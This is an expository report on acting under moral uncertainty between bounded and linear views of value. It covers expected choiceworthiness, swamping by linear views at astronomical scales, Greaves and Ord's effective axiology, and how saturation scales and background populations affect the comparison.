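# Moral uncertainty between bounded and linear views of value

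## Bounded and linear value, and the problem of being unsure between them

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and by how much. On a *linear view*, achievable value grows without limit in proportion to the resources that people use well, so twice as many flourishing worlds are twice as good. On a *bounded view*, value approaches an upper limit, so past a certain point further worlds add next to nothing. Which view is true makes no difference to most everyday decisions, but it makes a very large difference to judgments about the long-run future, because the part of the universe that humanity could affect contains about 10^22 stars and everyone alive today lives around one of them.

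A thoughtful person may find something right in both views and so need a way to combine them. Any way of doing so faces the worry that the linear view will settle the combined verdict, even for someone who thinks it probably false, because astronomically more seems to be at stake on it. This is usually called *swamping*.

### What a value function measures

A value function assigns a number to each possible future, with higher numbers for better futures. Ranking the futures isn't enough to settle those numbers. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the values could be 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 2 and 1. Comparisons between gambles show how large the differences in value are relative to each other. Suppose someone judges a guarantee of some future F exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of a superb future and a 70% chance of extinction. Then F's value lies 30% of the way from extinction's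 to the superb future's. If extinction is 0 and the superb future is 100, F is 30. If extinction is −5 and the superb future is 5, F is −2, which represents the same judgment on a different scale.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this idea exact. Call a set of possible outcomes, with probabilities that sum to 1, a *prospect*. Suppose a person's ordering of prospects meets four conditions:

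- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: a strict ranking survives a small enough change in the probabilities.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, never reverses their order.

Then there is a function v such that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. A prospect's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. According to the theorem as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, v is unique "up to positive affine transformation". If v represents the ordering, so does av + b, for any positive a and any b. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in where they place zero and in the size of a degree,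 but the ratio of one rise in temperature to another is the same on both scales. The zero point and unit of value are also chosen by convention, and only the ratios between differences in value carry information.

Some moral views can't be represented by a value function because they treat certain pairs of outcomes as incomparable, which violates completeness. Even when a view has a value function, that function ranks prospects but doesn't determine what anyone may do. MacAskill (2025) observes in *Better Futures* that a person could accept that a risky prospect is better than a safe one and still think it wrong to take that risk with other people's lives.

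*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, sets its scale of value by assigning 0 to extinction and 1 to the *best feasible future*. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. The best feasible future is about as good as could happen if things went exceptionally well. More exactly, it is at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over how the future might go. A *mostly-great future* is one worth more than 0.5 on this scale.

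The essay also describes a future that many people would happily settle for. In a *common-sense utopia*, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all very happy and free to live as they like as long as they harm nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. All of this is within our solar system. Linear and bounded views differ most sharply on how close such a future comes to the best feasible one.

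### Why people find each view plausible

The case for the linear view starts from the idea that a good life is no less good because a similar life is going on a billion light years away. So one more flourishing life, or one more flourishing planet, should add the same value whether it is the thousandth or the trillionth. Philosophers call the underlying property *separability*, which means that one can divide the world into regions of space and time, value each by itself, and add up the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, at large scales, only linear views have this property. Anyone who rejects linearity must therefore accept that the importance of a new settlement depends on how many others already thrive in galaxies its inhabitants will never see. The best-known linear view is total utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it. In Forethought's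 *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill proposes a bounded replacement for total utilitarianism but grants that there are "fairly strong arguments" for it.

The case for a bounded view starts from a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Taking the gamble looks mad, but on a linear view it is far better. Common-sense utopia uses one star system out of 10^22, so a linear view values it at about 10^-22, while a 0.001% chance of a future worth 1 is worth 10^-5. The gamble is therefore worth about 10^17 times as much, and it would still be the better option if its chance of success were a quadrillion times smaller. Letting tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do is usually called *fanaticism*.

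Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024), in *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, describe an older version of the problem from gambling, the St. Petersburg game. A fair coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the player receives 2^n dollars if that takes n flips. Each possible number of flips adds one dollar to the expected payout, so the total is infinite. Someone who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any finite price to play, and should prefer the game to any payout it could produce. An upper limit on value blocks this kind of reasoning. If nothing can be worth more than 1, then a 0.001% chance of anything, with extinction otherwise, is worth at most 0.00001, far less than a guaranteed good future.

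Avoiding fanaticism is one reason to think value is bounded, and *The Saturation View* gives another. It rests on the idea that near-duplicates matter less and less. Michelangelo's *David*, for example, had a value when it was first made that its thousandth replica lacks. If the same is true of experiences, and experiences can vary only so much, then total value has an upper limit.

These two lines of thought cannot both be right. If every additional good world adds the same positive amount of value, enough of them will exceed any limit. We have to give up either that assumption or the verdict on the gamble, and both are hard to give up.

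A bounded view must also specify what the limit applies to. On a *difference-making view*, it applies to the difference humanity makes rather than to the value of the whole universe, which may already contain a great deal of good that humanity never affects. A bounded view also needs a *saturation scale*, k, which is the quantity of good over which value levels off.

### Credence and expected choiceworthiness

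A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. *Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than facts. A person could know exactly how many worlds each policy would settle and how happy their inhabitants would be, and still not know how much better the larger civilisation would be.

The most common proposal for acting under such uncertainty is *maximizing expected choiceworthiness* (MEC), which is modeled on expected value. An option's *choiceworthiness* on a moral view is the strength of the reasons for it according to that view. To apply MEC, one multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each view by one's credence in that view, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

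*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates the rule with the case of Susan, a doctor who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a welfare level of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers fully, at 100. If Susan splits the drug, both survive at 49. Susan is sure that welfare simply adds up, but she has a credence of 0.5 that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and 0.5 that it counts as much as a human's.

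| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug scores highest, although it is not the best option on either theory. Susan can be certain that it is slightly wrong and still have good reason to choose it, since each alternative has an even chance of being seriously wrong. The result does not depend on equal credences. With a credence of p in the theory on which chimpanzees count fully, splitting scores 49 + 49p, against 50 for Anne and 100p for Charlotte, so it scores highest for any p between about 0.02 and 0.96.

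MacAskill and colleagues defend treating a moral question like a bet by arguing that expected value already governs bets on matters that involve no chance. The claim that the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7. They also give the case of Sophie, who is sure she ought not to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt concerns the facts about chickens' minds or the moral standard for being a person, and it would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

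The simplest rival is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible and ignore the rest. The rule cannot settle a choice when credence is evenly divided, and its result depends on how one distinguishes theories. A person with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If she then noticed that her 60% was split equally between two slightly different versions, she would have to follow the rival, even if both versions still favoured the same option. Philosophers such as Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman raise a more radical objection, that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on her beliefs about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this position externalism. If they are right, there is no reason to combine theories according to one's credence in them. But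 someone unsure whether value is linear or bounded cannot look up the true principles, and still has to decide using the beliefs she has.

Both of Susan's theories put the same value on Anne's welfare, so their numbers share a unit and adding them makes sense. Linear and bounded views have no obvious common unit.

### A running example

A small model brings out the contrast. Let x be the number of star systems that humanity puts to good use, from 0 up to at most N = 10^22. On the linear view, value is

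L(x) = x.

On the bounded view, it is proportional to

B(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), with k ≈ 0.62.

The limit in B applies to what humanity achieves, so this is a difference-making view. k is set so that common-sense utopia, at x = 1, is worth 0.8 of the limit, the figure Moorhouse and MacAskill use for bounded views in one of their illustrations. The formula is then equivalent to 1 − 5^(−x), so each further star system closes four-fifths of the remaining gap to the limit. A second system brings the total to 0.96 and a third to 0.992. Dividing L by N puts both views on the scale from extinction at 0 to the best feasible future at 1.

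| Future | x | Linear value | Bounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 10^-22 | 0.8 |
| The whole Milky Way | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^-11 | 1 (almost exactly) |
| Half of all star systems | 5 × 10^21 | 0.5 | 1 (almost exactly) |
| Best feasible future | 10^22 | 1 | 1 (almost exactly) |

Among other simplifications, the model counts a star system as either well used or not, whereas on most linear views the best uses of matter and energy are probably many times better than good ones. A solar system of happy people living roughly as people live now may fall far short of the best that one star could support, so 10^-22 is, if anything, too high an estimate of the value of common-sense utopia.

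The model also contains no bads, such as suffering, which makes the bounded view look more tolerant. Suppose that one star system among the 10^22 held only bads, and that the bounded view scored goods and bads separately, with the same curve for each. The goods would score almost exactly 1 and the bads −0.8, for a total of 0.2, so the civilisation would not even be mostly great. If the view instead subtracted the bads from the goods before applying the curve, the one bad system would make no visible difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate scoring is more natural, and they conclude that only a narrow class of bounded views is tolerant at all. The bounded view in the example belongs to that class because the example contains no bads.

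They call a view *easygoing* if it has this kind of tolerance, so that a wide range of futures counts as mostly great, and *fussy* if only a narrow range does. To test a view, they ask how likely a mostly-great future would be if humanity survived but nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes as such. If the answer is very low, say under 1%, the view is fussy. In the example, a future is mostly great on the linear view only if humanity puts more than 5 × 10^21 star systems to good use, while on the bounded view 0.43 of one system is enough. Nearly any future in which things go well in our own solar system meets the bounded standard, but meeting the linear one takes a civilisation that spreads across most of the reachable universe and uses what it finds there well.

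### The break-even probability

One number captures the disagreement. Imagine a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The *break-even probability* is the p at which the two are exactly as good as each other. Write C for common-sense utopia, F for the best feasible future and E for extinction. At the break-even point

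p · v(F) + (1 − p) · v(E) = v(C).

With v(F) = 1 and v(E) = 0, the left side reduces to p, so p = v(C). The break-even probability simply is the value of common-sense utopia. Without those stipulations the solution is

p = (v(C) − v(E)) / (v(F) − v(E)),

a ratio of two differences. Shifting the zero point or stretching the unit leaves it unchanged, so one can state the number for each view separately without first finding a scale that they share.

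Someone certain of the bounded view should want at least a 0.8 chance of the best feasible future before preferring the gamble to a safe and happy solar system. For someone certain of the linear view, the threshold is 10^-22, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 73 times in a row. They should prefer the gamble at any chance above that, even when it would almost certainly end in extinction.

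Neither figure suits someone who is drawn to both views. Suppose she gives each view a credence of 0.5, the default split in this report. Averaging the two figures yields 0.4, which would leave common-sense utopia a little short of mostly great. But that average treats the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on both views. Choosing a different unit for either view would change the result, so the average doesn't settle which figure she should use.

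## Why a weighted sum of the two views behaves linearly at large scale

The simple average of 0.4 depended on an arbitrary choice of unit. We could instead choose the unit by assuming that the two views agree about small amounts of value. If all that humanity ever achieved were one happy village, a second village should add about as much value on a bounded view as on a linear one, because the total would still be far below the bounded view's limit. Philosophers dispute whether this or any other method can put the two views on one scale, but we will assume for now that this one does.

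The bounded value function must then start with the same slope as the linear one. B(x) has a slope of 1/k at zero, so multiplying it by k is enough. With credence p in the linear view and 1 − p in the bounded view, MEC gives a future with x well-used star systems the value

V(x) = p·x + (1 − p)·k(1 − e^(−x/k)).

The slope of V says how much a little more good is worth once humanity has x star systems in good use:

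V′(x) = p + (1 − p)·e^(−x/k).

The slope is 1 at x = 0 for any p. With k ≈ 0.62, the exponential term falls to 0.008 after three star systems and to about one ten-millionth after ten, leaving a slope of almost exactly p.

An even mixture of a bounded and a linear view never levels off, because the linear part keeps rising at a constant rate after the bounded part flattens out. The total rises faster at first and then approaches a straight line. This happens even with only 1% credence in the linear view. At that credence, the first star system adds 0.50, the second 0.11 and the third 0.03, while the tenth and the ten-billionth each add 0.01.

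The slope of the mixture approaches p for any smooth curve that rises ever more slowly toward a limit, not just the exponential, because the slope of such a curve approaches zero. The curve's shape affects only how quickly this happens.

### How large a future has to be

The linear term in V overtakes the bounded term at the x where p·x = (1 − p)·k(1 − e^(−x/k)). At a credence of 50% in the linear view, the linear term is larger for every x above zero, because x is then always greater than k(1 − e^(−x/k)). In common-sense utopia, for example, the linear term is 0.5 and the bounded term is 0.25. At lower credences, the linear term overtakes the bounded one at about x = k(1 − p)/p, which is 62 star systems for a credence of 1% and 620,000 for a credence of one in a million. Even 620,000 star systems is only about a millionth of the Milky Way.

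The same formula gives the credence in the linear view at which the two terms are equal when humanity uses everything within reach. With x = N = 10^22, that credence is about k/N, or 6 × 10^-23. At any higher credence, the linear view accounts for most of the value of the best feasible future.

The break-even probability is V(1)/V(N), because extinction has value 0. With credence split evenly between the two views, this is 0.75 divided by 5 × 10^21, or about 1.5 × 10^-22. Moving half of one's credence from the linear view to the bounded view therefore raises the threshold by only 50%, from about 10^-22.

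| Credence in the linear view | Star systems at which the linear term overtakes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any number above 0 | 1.5 × 10^-22 |
| 0.01 | 62 | 5 × 10^-21 |
| 10^-6 | 620,000 | 5 × 10^-17 |
| 6 × 10^-23 | 10^22 | 0.4 |

The bottom row gives the same 0.4 as the simple average, because at that credence the two views contribute equally to the gap between extinction and the best feasible future. So the choice of unit matters as much as whether credence in the linear view is 50% or almost zero.

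### What swamping requires

The result assumes that the common scale is fixed at small quantities, that the person is risk-neutral across moral views, and that her options differ in how much of the reachable universe they affect.

The first assumption matters a great deal, as the bottom row of the table shows, but the linear term still dominates at large scale after modest changes to the scale of bounded value. If each unit of bounded value counted a thousand times more than the model allows, then with 1% credence in the linear view, the crossing would move from 62 star systems to about 62,000. The bounded term could keep up with the linear term only if the exchange rate grew with the size of the reachable universe.

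Under risk neutrality, a one-in-a-million credence in a view on which a million units are at stake counts exactly as much as certainty that one unit is at stake. Someone might reject this and ignore views she finds wildly improbable. That would resolve the cases in the lower rows of the table, but it wouldn't help a person who gives equal credence to both views, because neither credence is small enough to ignore.

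The third assumption fails when options tie on the linear view. For example, a guarantee that humanity puts half of all reachable star systems to good use ties with a gamble that has a 50% chance of putting all of them to good use and a 50% chance of extinction. On the linear view, both are worth 5 × 10^21. On the bounded view, the guarantee is worth twice as much as the gamble, so MEC recommends it if the bounded view has any credence at all. But if the two views have equal credence, raising the gamble's chance of success by only a little over 3 × 10^-23 would reverse the recommendation.

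The bounded view can also prevail when only small quantities are at stake. Suppose the choice is between one well-used star system for certain and a chance q of two, with extinction otherwise. The gamble is better on the linear view if q is above 0.5, and on the bounded view only if q is above 0.83. For the mixture, the threshold is 0.58 with even credence and 0.82 with 1% credence in the linear view. Credences therefore affect the choice substantially at this scale, as one would naively expect them to at every scale. If q is 0.55, a person with even credence should take the single star system, as the bounded view recommends.

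But a choice about our own solar system has small stakes only if it barely affects the prospects of wider settlement. On the linear view, a policy that guaranteed common-sense utopia but lowered the chance of settling the whole Milky Way by one in a billion would lose 500 star systems in expectation. On the bounded view, the guarantee is worth at most k, so with equal credence in the two views, the weighted sum is lower with the policy than without it.

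### The precedent in population ethics

There is already a result of this kind in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) consider someone who has some credence in each of several axiologies. The *total view* adds up everyone's wellbeing, and the *average view* takes the mean. On *variable-value views*, extra lives count for less as the population grows, and the value contributed by numbers alone approaches a ceiling, so these views closely resemble the bounded view. *Person-affecting views* count only people who already exist or who will exist whatever one does. Greaves and Ord rank options by their expected value across the axiologies, which amounts to MEC, and call the resulting ranking the person's *effective axiology*.

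One of the three choices they apply it to is whether to add a single person whose life is worth living but below the average. On the total view, this is an improvement equal to the new person's wellbeing, regardless of how many others there are. On the average and variable-value views, it can be a loss, but the loss shrinks toward zero as the existing population grows. On person-affecting views, it is neutral.

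Another choice would give the present generation slightly better lives but slightly raise the risk of extinction. In the last, present people must decide whether to make a sacrifice so that humanity can settle other planets. In these two cases, as in the model with L and B, the total view's stakes grow without limit as the possible future population grows, while the stakes on the opposing side stay below a fixed ceiling.

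In all three cases, then, the ratio of the total view's stakes to those of rival views goes to infinity as the population grows. So with any credence in the total view above zero, the effective axiology agrees with the total view at every population size beyond some threshold. This holds for any exchange rate between the views that doesn't change with population size.

Philosophers designed variable-value views to behave like the total view when populations are small and like the average view when they are large. Greaves and Ord point out that, ironically, dividing one's credence between the total and average views does the reverse, producing an effective axiology that behaves like the total view when the population is large.

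A rival view can stop the total view from dominating the weighted sum at large scale only if it ranks the options the other way, by a difference in value that also grows without limit. Greaves and Ord mention a "Reverse Total View", which assigns every outcome the negative of its value on the total view, but nobody believes it. A bounded view cannot assign differences that grow without limit, because no two outcomes can differ in value by more than the distance between its upper and lower limits.

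The linear view that prevails need not be the total view. On a *critical-level view*, a new life adds its wellbeing minus a fixed amount α, so lives with wellbeing below α make the world worse even when they are worth living. The total view is the case where α is zero. These views are all linear in population size, so MEC in effect combines them into one. A credence of 40% in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level α has the same effect as 50% in a single view with critical level α/5. Whether the combined view favours growth depends on how good the extra lives would be. If they were mediocre, or if most of the person's credence went to views with a high critical level, the combined view could count against growth and still outweigh the other views.

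A theorem about limits doesn't establish whether any real population is large enough, so Greaves and Ord work through some rough figures for someone torn between the total view and a person-affecting view, assuming both place the same value on benefits to people alive now. Suppose humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion people per century, each living for a hundred years. Suppose also that if everyone alive gave up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing, the probability of imminent extinction would fall by one in 100,000. On the total view, the sacrifice gains a tenth of a generation's wellbeing and loses a thousandth, so its net gain is 99 times as large as the net loss on the person-affecting view. The weighted sum therefore favours the sacrifice even if credence in the total view is only about 1% as large as credence in the person-affecting view.

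The imbalance is far greater for settlement. Suppose that present people accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century, and that this leads to 100,000 settled planets, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The total view then favours settlement 100 million times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it. With only ten settlements, each lasting a thousand years, the ratio would still be about 50. These estimates are crude, and they assume that both views value benefits to present people equally. Greaves and Ord say that methods which statistically equalize the views' stakes make it much harder, though not always impossible, for one view to overpower the other.

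### The effective Repugnant Conclusion

Derek Parfit showed that the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very well-off people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better, because enough slightly positive lives can add up to any total. Many people reject the total view for this reason. Greaves and Ord show that someone who rejects it but uses MEC and has even a little credence in it still faces an *effective* Repugnant Conclusion. Her effective axiology ranks a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives above any given population of excellent ones.

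Because MEC pools critical levels, strictly speaking it implies only a weaker version, in which the lives are barely above the pooled level. If most of a person's credence in linear views goes to the total view, her pooled level is close to zero and the two versions hardly differ.

Greaves and Ord partly defend the effective conclusion. They argue that it is easier to believe than the original Repugnant Conclusion, because on most rival views the excellent lives are better by only a moderate margin, while on the total view the larger population's advantage grows without limit. Someone can think the Repugnant Conclusion false and still see why the risk of being wrong about it should matter to her. Even so, Greaves and Ord expect many people to find the effective conclusion repugnant.

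Greaves and Ord judge these results case by case. They compare the results about extinction and settlement to buying home insurance, which is sensible even though a claim is unlikely. They argue that an honest inquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total and critical-level views, and that what those views recommend in these cases overrides only mild preferences on the other side. The effective Repugnant Conclusion, however, holds at arbitrarily low credence and recommends something most people find abhorrent. They think it may be more like handing one's wallet to a stranger who promises astronomical benefits in return, and they accept that it counts against MEC in its full generality. They would respond by modifying MEC narrowly to deal with extreme cases. They also concede that rejecting MEC because of the more ordinary results "does not seem unreasonable".

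The insurance comparison fits the extinction example, where the ratio is 99 and the credences are ordinary, but it fits the choice between common-sense utopia and the best feasible future less well. In that choice, a person with an ordinary credence of one half in each view should accept near-certain extinction for a chance of about 1.5 × 10^-22 of the best feasible future, and extinction is a serious loss even on the bounded view.

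Other philosophers have mostly kept MEC and left the problem open. MacAskill and colleagues apply the pooled critical level to practical ethics, where it complicates a popular argument for vegetarianism, that eating meat risks a grave wrong while abstaining risks nothing. Some farm animals may have lives above the pooled level, and bringing them into existence would then have positive expected value. They regard domination by high-stakes theories as a difficulty that MEC shares with expected value reasoning about ordinary facts. Greaves took a similar view in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism*. She favoured MEC over its rivals but called the problem a "largely open research question".

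The economist Tyler Cowen had found a more general form of the difficulty two decades earlier. His paper *What do we learn from the repugnant conclusion?* (1996) proved that no ranking of social outcomes can at once cover every possible case, give weight to both total utility and other values, and keep each value from vanishing in importance. McLaughlin's essay *The train to crazy town* presents the consequence as a dilemma. As utility increases, either the value of each further unit falls toward zero, or utility eventually outweighs everything else. The first happens under the bounded view, and the second happens under V because its slope never falls below p.

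McLaughlin extends the dilemma to moral uncertainty, but goes too far in claiming that none of the usual ways of combining theories prevents utilitarian considerations from dominating decisions. A person who follows only her most credible theory, and who finds the bounded view most credible, will never let further galaxies outweigh a good future close to home. She still faces the other half of the dilemma, since beyond a certain point further galaxies count for almost nothing in her decisions, even if she thinks it 49% likely that they matter as much as the first.

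## Where bounded value levels off compared with the resources within reach

The bounded view in the running example levels off within a few star systems, but other bounded views could level off much later. If a view levelled off only far beyond anything humanity could achieve, its limit would make no difference in practice. A bounded view therefore differs in practice from the linear one only if its saturation scale, k, is well below the amount of resources within reach.

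Physics limits that quantity. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a light signal that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region within that distance the *affectable universe*. It contains less than 5% of the currently observable galaxies, and the share is shrinking. Moorhouse and MacAskill put its contents at 20 billion galaxies and 10^22 stars, which is the N of the running example. Gott, Jurić and colleagues (2005), in *A Map of the Universe*, estimated that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. This fivefold difference matters only for views whose saturation scale is close to these figures. Ord's limits also assume the standard cosmological model, and he warns that they may not hold if the expansion of space does not keep accelerating.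 If much more were within reach, some bounded views that now look linear in practice would level off well below the new total.

### Three saturation scales

In the running example, one well-used star system achieves 0.8 of the limit. If the curve keeps the same exponential form but it takes the whole Milky Way to achieve 0.8, k rises from 0.62 to 3.1 × 10^11. If it takes the whole affectable universe, k rises to 6.2 × 10^21.

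| Resources that achieve 0.8 of the limit | k, in star systems | Value of common-sense utopia (best feasible future = 1) | Star systems in a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | 0.62 | 0.8 | at least 0.43 |
| The Milky Way | 3.1 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^-12 | at least 2.2 × 10^11 |
| The affectable universe | 6.2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^-22 | at least 3.2 × 10^21 |
| No limit (linear view) | – | 10^-22 | more than 5 × 10^21 |

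With k at the scale of the affectable universe, the bounded view behaves much like the linear one. Common-sense utopia is worth twice as much as on the linear view, but that is still almost nothing, and a mostly-great future requires about a third of all the resources within reach instead of half. If k were ten times N, it would require 49%.

On the galaxy-scale view, a flourishing Milky Way has a value of 0.8, so humanity should not risk one for the rest of the affectable universe unless the chance of success is above 80%. On the linear view, a chance of one in 20 billion would be enough. The two views can agree about futures much smaller than a galaxy, because value on the galaxy-scale view is still nearly linear there. For example, someone with the galaxy-scale view should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a one-in-300-billion chance of the best feasible future.

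So with a galaxy-scale limit, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, still beats a guarantee of common-sense utopia. A limit was attractive because it seemed to avoid this conclusion. When k is much larger than 1 and much smaller than N, common-sense utopia is worth about 1/k. The guarantee beats the gamble only if 1/k is more than 0.00001, so value has to level off over fewer than about 100,000 star systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill say in a footnote that bounded views with higher limits seem under-motivated because they become more like the linear view and give up the intuition about common-sense utopia.

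### A limit on the value of the whole universe

So far the limit has applied to what humanity achieves, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more natural to apply it to the value of the universe as a whole. They argue that such a view is linear in practice, however low its limit. The universe is probably large enough to contain a vast number of other civilisations. In that case, humanity can change the total value by only a tiny fraction, and a smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range.

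To test the argument, let W be the amount of good, measured in star systems, that exists elsewhere whatever humanity does. Humanity's contribution to value is then B(W + x) − B(W). Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, report that the universe must be at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach. If the unreachable part held as much good per galaxy as the best feasible future, W would be at least 1.5 × 10^24.

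For a contribution of size Δ,

B(W + Δ) − B(W) ≈ B′(W)·Δ + ½·B″(W)·Δ².

The term in Δ is linear, and the term in Δ² measures how far the curve bends away from a straight line. The bend is negligible if

|B″/B′|·Δ ≪ 1

all the way from W to W + Δ, where ≪ means "much less than". What matters is how quickly the slope changes in proportion to itself.

Consider first the curve x/(x + k). At W, the ratio |B″/B′| is 2/(W + k), so the curve is nearly straight whenever Δ is small beside W + k. Humanity's contribution works out at exactly

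(k/(W + k)) · x/(x + W + k).

This is the original curve with the saturation scale raised from k to W + k and the limit multiplied by k/(W + k). If k is 0.25, common-sense utopia in an otherwise empty universe achieves 0.8 of the limit, as in the running example. If W is 1.5 × 10^24, the same utopia is worth 1.01 × 10^-22 of the best feasible future, so the view is linear to within 1%.

For the exponential curve, |B″/B′| is 1/k everywhere, and W drops out of the test. Humanity's contribution is

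e^(−W/k) · (1 − e^(−x/k)),

which is the original curve multiplied by a constant. Common-sense utopia is still worth 0.8 of the best feasible future, however much good there is elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument fails here because a contribution can be tiny compared with the total and still be large compared with k. The exponential isn't a lone exception, either. Some bounded curves, such as the error function from statistics, bend more sharply relative to their slope as they approach the limit.

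The test covers only the shape of a value curve, not how much value is at stake. Any smooth curve of this kind is almost flat close to its limit, so humanity's actions can change the total value very little. Suppose we set the common scale as before, by making the views agree about the first bit of good in an otherwise empty universe. With W at 1.5 × 10^24, the best feasible future is then worth about 3 × 10^-28 of a star system on the curve x/(x + k). On the exponential curve, its value is a decimal with about 10^24 zeros after the point. A view can therefore be linear in shape but have so little weight that, in a weighted sum, it neither counts against the linear view nor noticeably strengthens it. If the views instead agreed about the next bit of good given what already exists, x/(x + k) would add its whole credence to the linear side, and the exponential would coincide with the difference-making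 view of the running example.

All of this treats W as known. Tarsney and Thomas themselves call the hypothesis of extraterrestrial civilisations "entirely speculative", and a person who applies the limit to the whole universe has to average over the possibilities. Suppose she gives probability q to the rest of the universe containing nothing of value, so that W is 0. She spreads the remaining probability evenly over totals between −1.5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^24, where a negative total means that suffering predominates, and her view has a lower limit of −1 to match its upper limit of 1. Across so wide a range, the average gain from x is proportional to x whatever the curve's shape, because the gains over all starting points sum to x times the distance between the limits. Her expected gain is therefore about

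q·B(x) + (1 − q)·x/(1.5 × 10^24).

This has the same form as a mixture of a bounded and a linear view, but here the linear term is small, reaching only about 1/150 even when x is N. At q = 0.1, common-sense utopia is worth 0.75 of the best feasible future. At q = 0.001 it is worth 0.1, and at one in a million about 10^-4, which is still 18 orders of magnitude above the linear figure. The claim that universe-wide limits are linear in practice therefore requires near certainty that there is a great deal of good or bad elsewhere.

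The universe may also be infinite. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) points out that if it already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, then by ordinary cardinal arithmetic no finite contribution changes either amount. Theories that add up value across the whole universe would then rank causing a catastrophe and preventing one as equally good. Putting a limit on the universe's total value doesn't solve this, because if the total good is infinite, value is at its upper limit whatever anyone does.

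### Population theories with a large background

Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result in population ethics. An *additive* theory gives each life a value of its own and sums these values, as the total and critical-level views do. The average view is not additive, since the effect of a new life depends on everyone else's welfare. But suppose that there is a background population of Z people, with average welfare c, whom no available choice affects. Adding n people at welfare u changes the overall average by

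n(u − c)/(Z + n).

If Z is much larger than n, this is almost exactly n(u − c)/Z, which is proportional to n. The average view then agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is c.

Tarsney and Thomas show that variable-value views converge on the same critical-level view as the background population grows. The convergence covers ratios between differences in value as well as the ranking of outcomes, so it also applies to choices under risk. They can calculate how large the background has to be for the average view, but not for variable-value views in general, because such a view may stay close to the total view up to an arbitrarily large population size.

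This does not defend the argument about universe-wide limits against the exponential case. Variable-value views multiply average welfare by a bounded function of population size, and their linear behaviour comes from the average, which a bounded function of total good does not include.

Tarsney and Thomas test how much the background matters in practice by asking what sacrifice the present generation should make to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. They assume 10^10 people alive now with average welfare 1, a future population of 10^17 with average welfare 2, a 50% risk of catastrophe, and a background with average welfare 0. The exchange rate is the loss in present average welfare that a small reduction in risk would justify, divided by that reduction.

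| View | Background population | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 2 |
| Average | 10^13 | 4,000 |
| Average | 10^20 | 2 × 10^7 |
| Critical-level | any | 2 × 10^7 |

If the rate is 2, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies giving up 2% of present welfare. If the rate is 2 × 10^7, cutting the risk by one in a billion justifies the same sacrifice.

These background sizes do not depend on aliens. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates in the past 500 million years. Discounting the mammals heavily for short lives and small brains gives the figure of 10^13. But Earth's past is a small background compared with a civilisation that spreads across the affectable universe, and in that case convergence would depend on life elsewhere.

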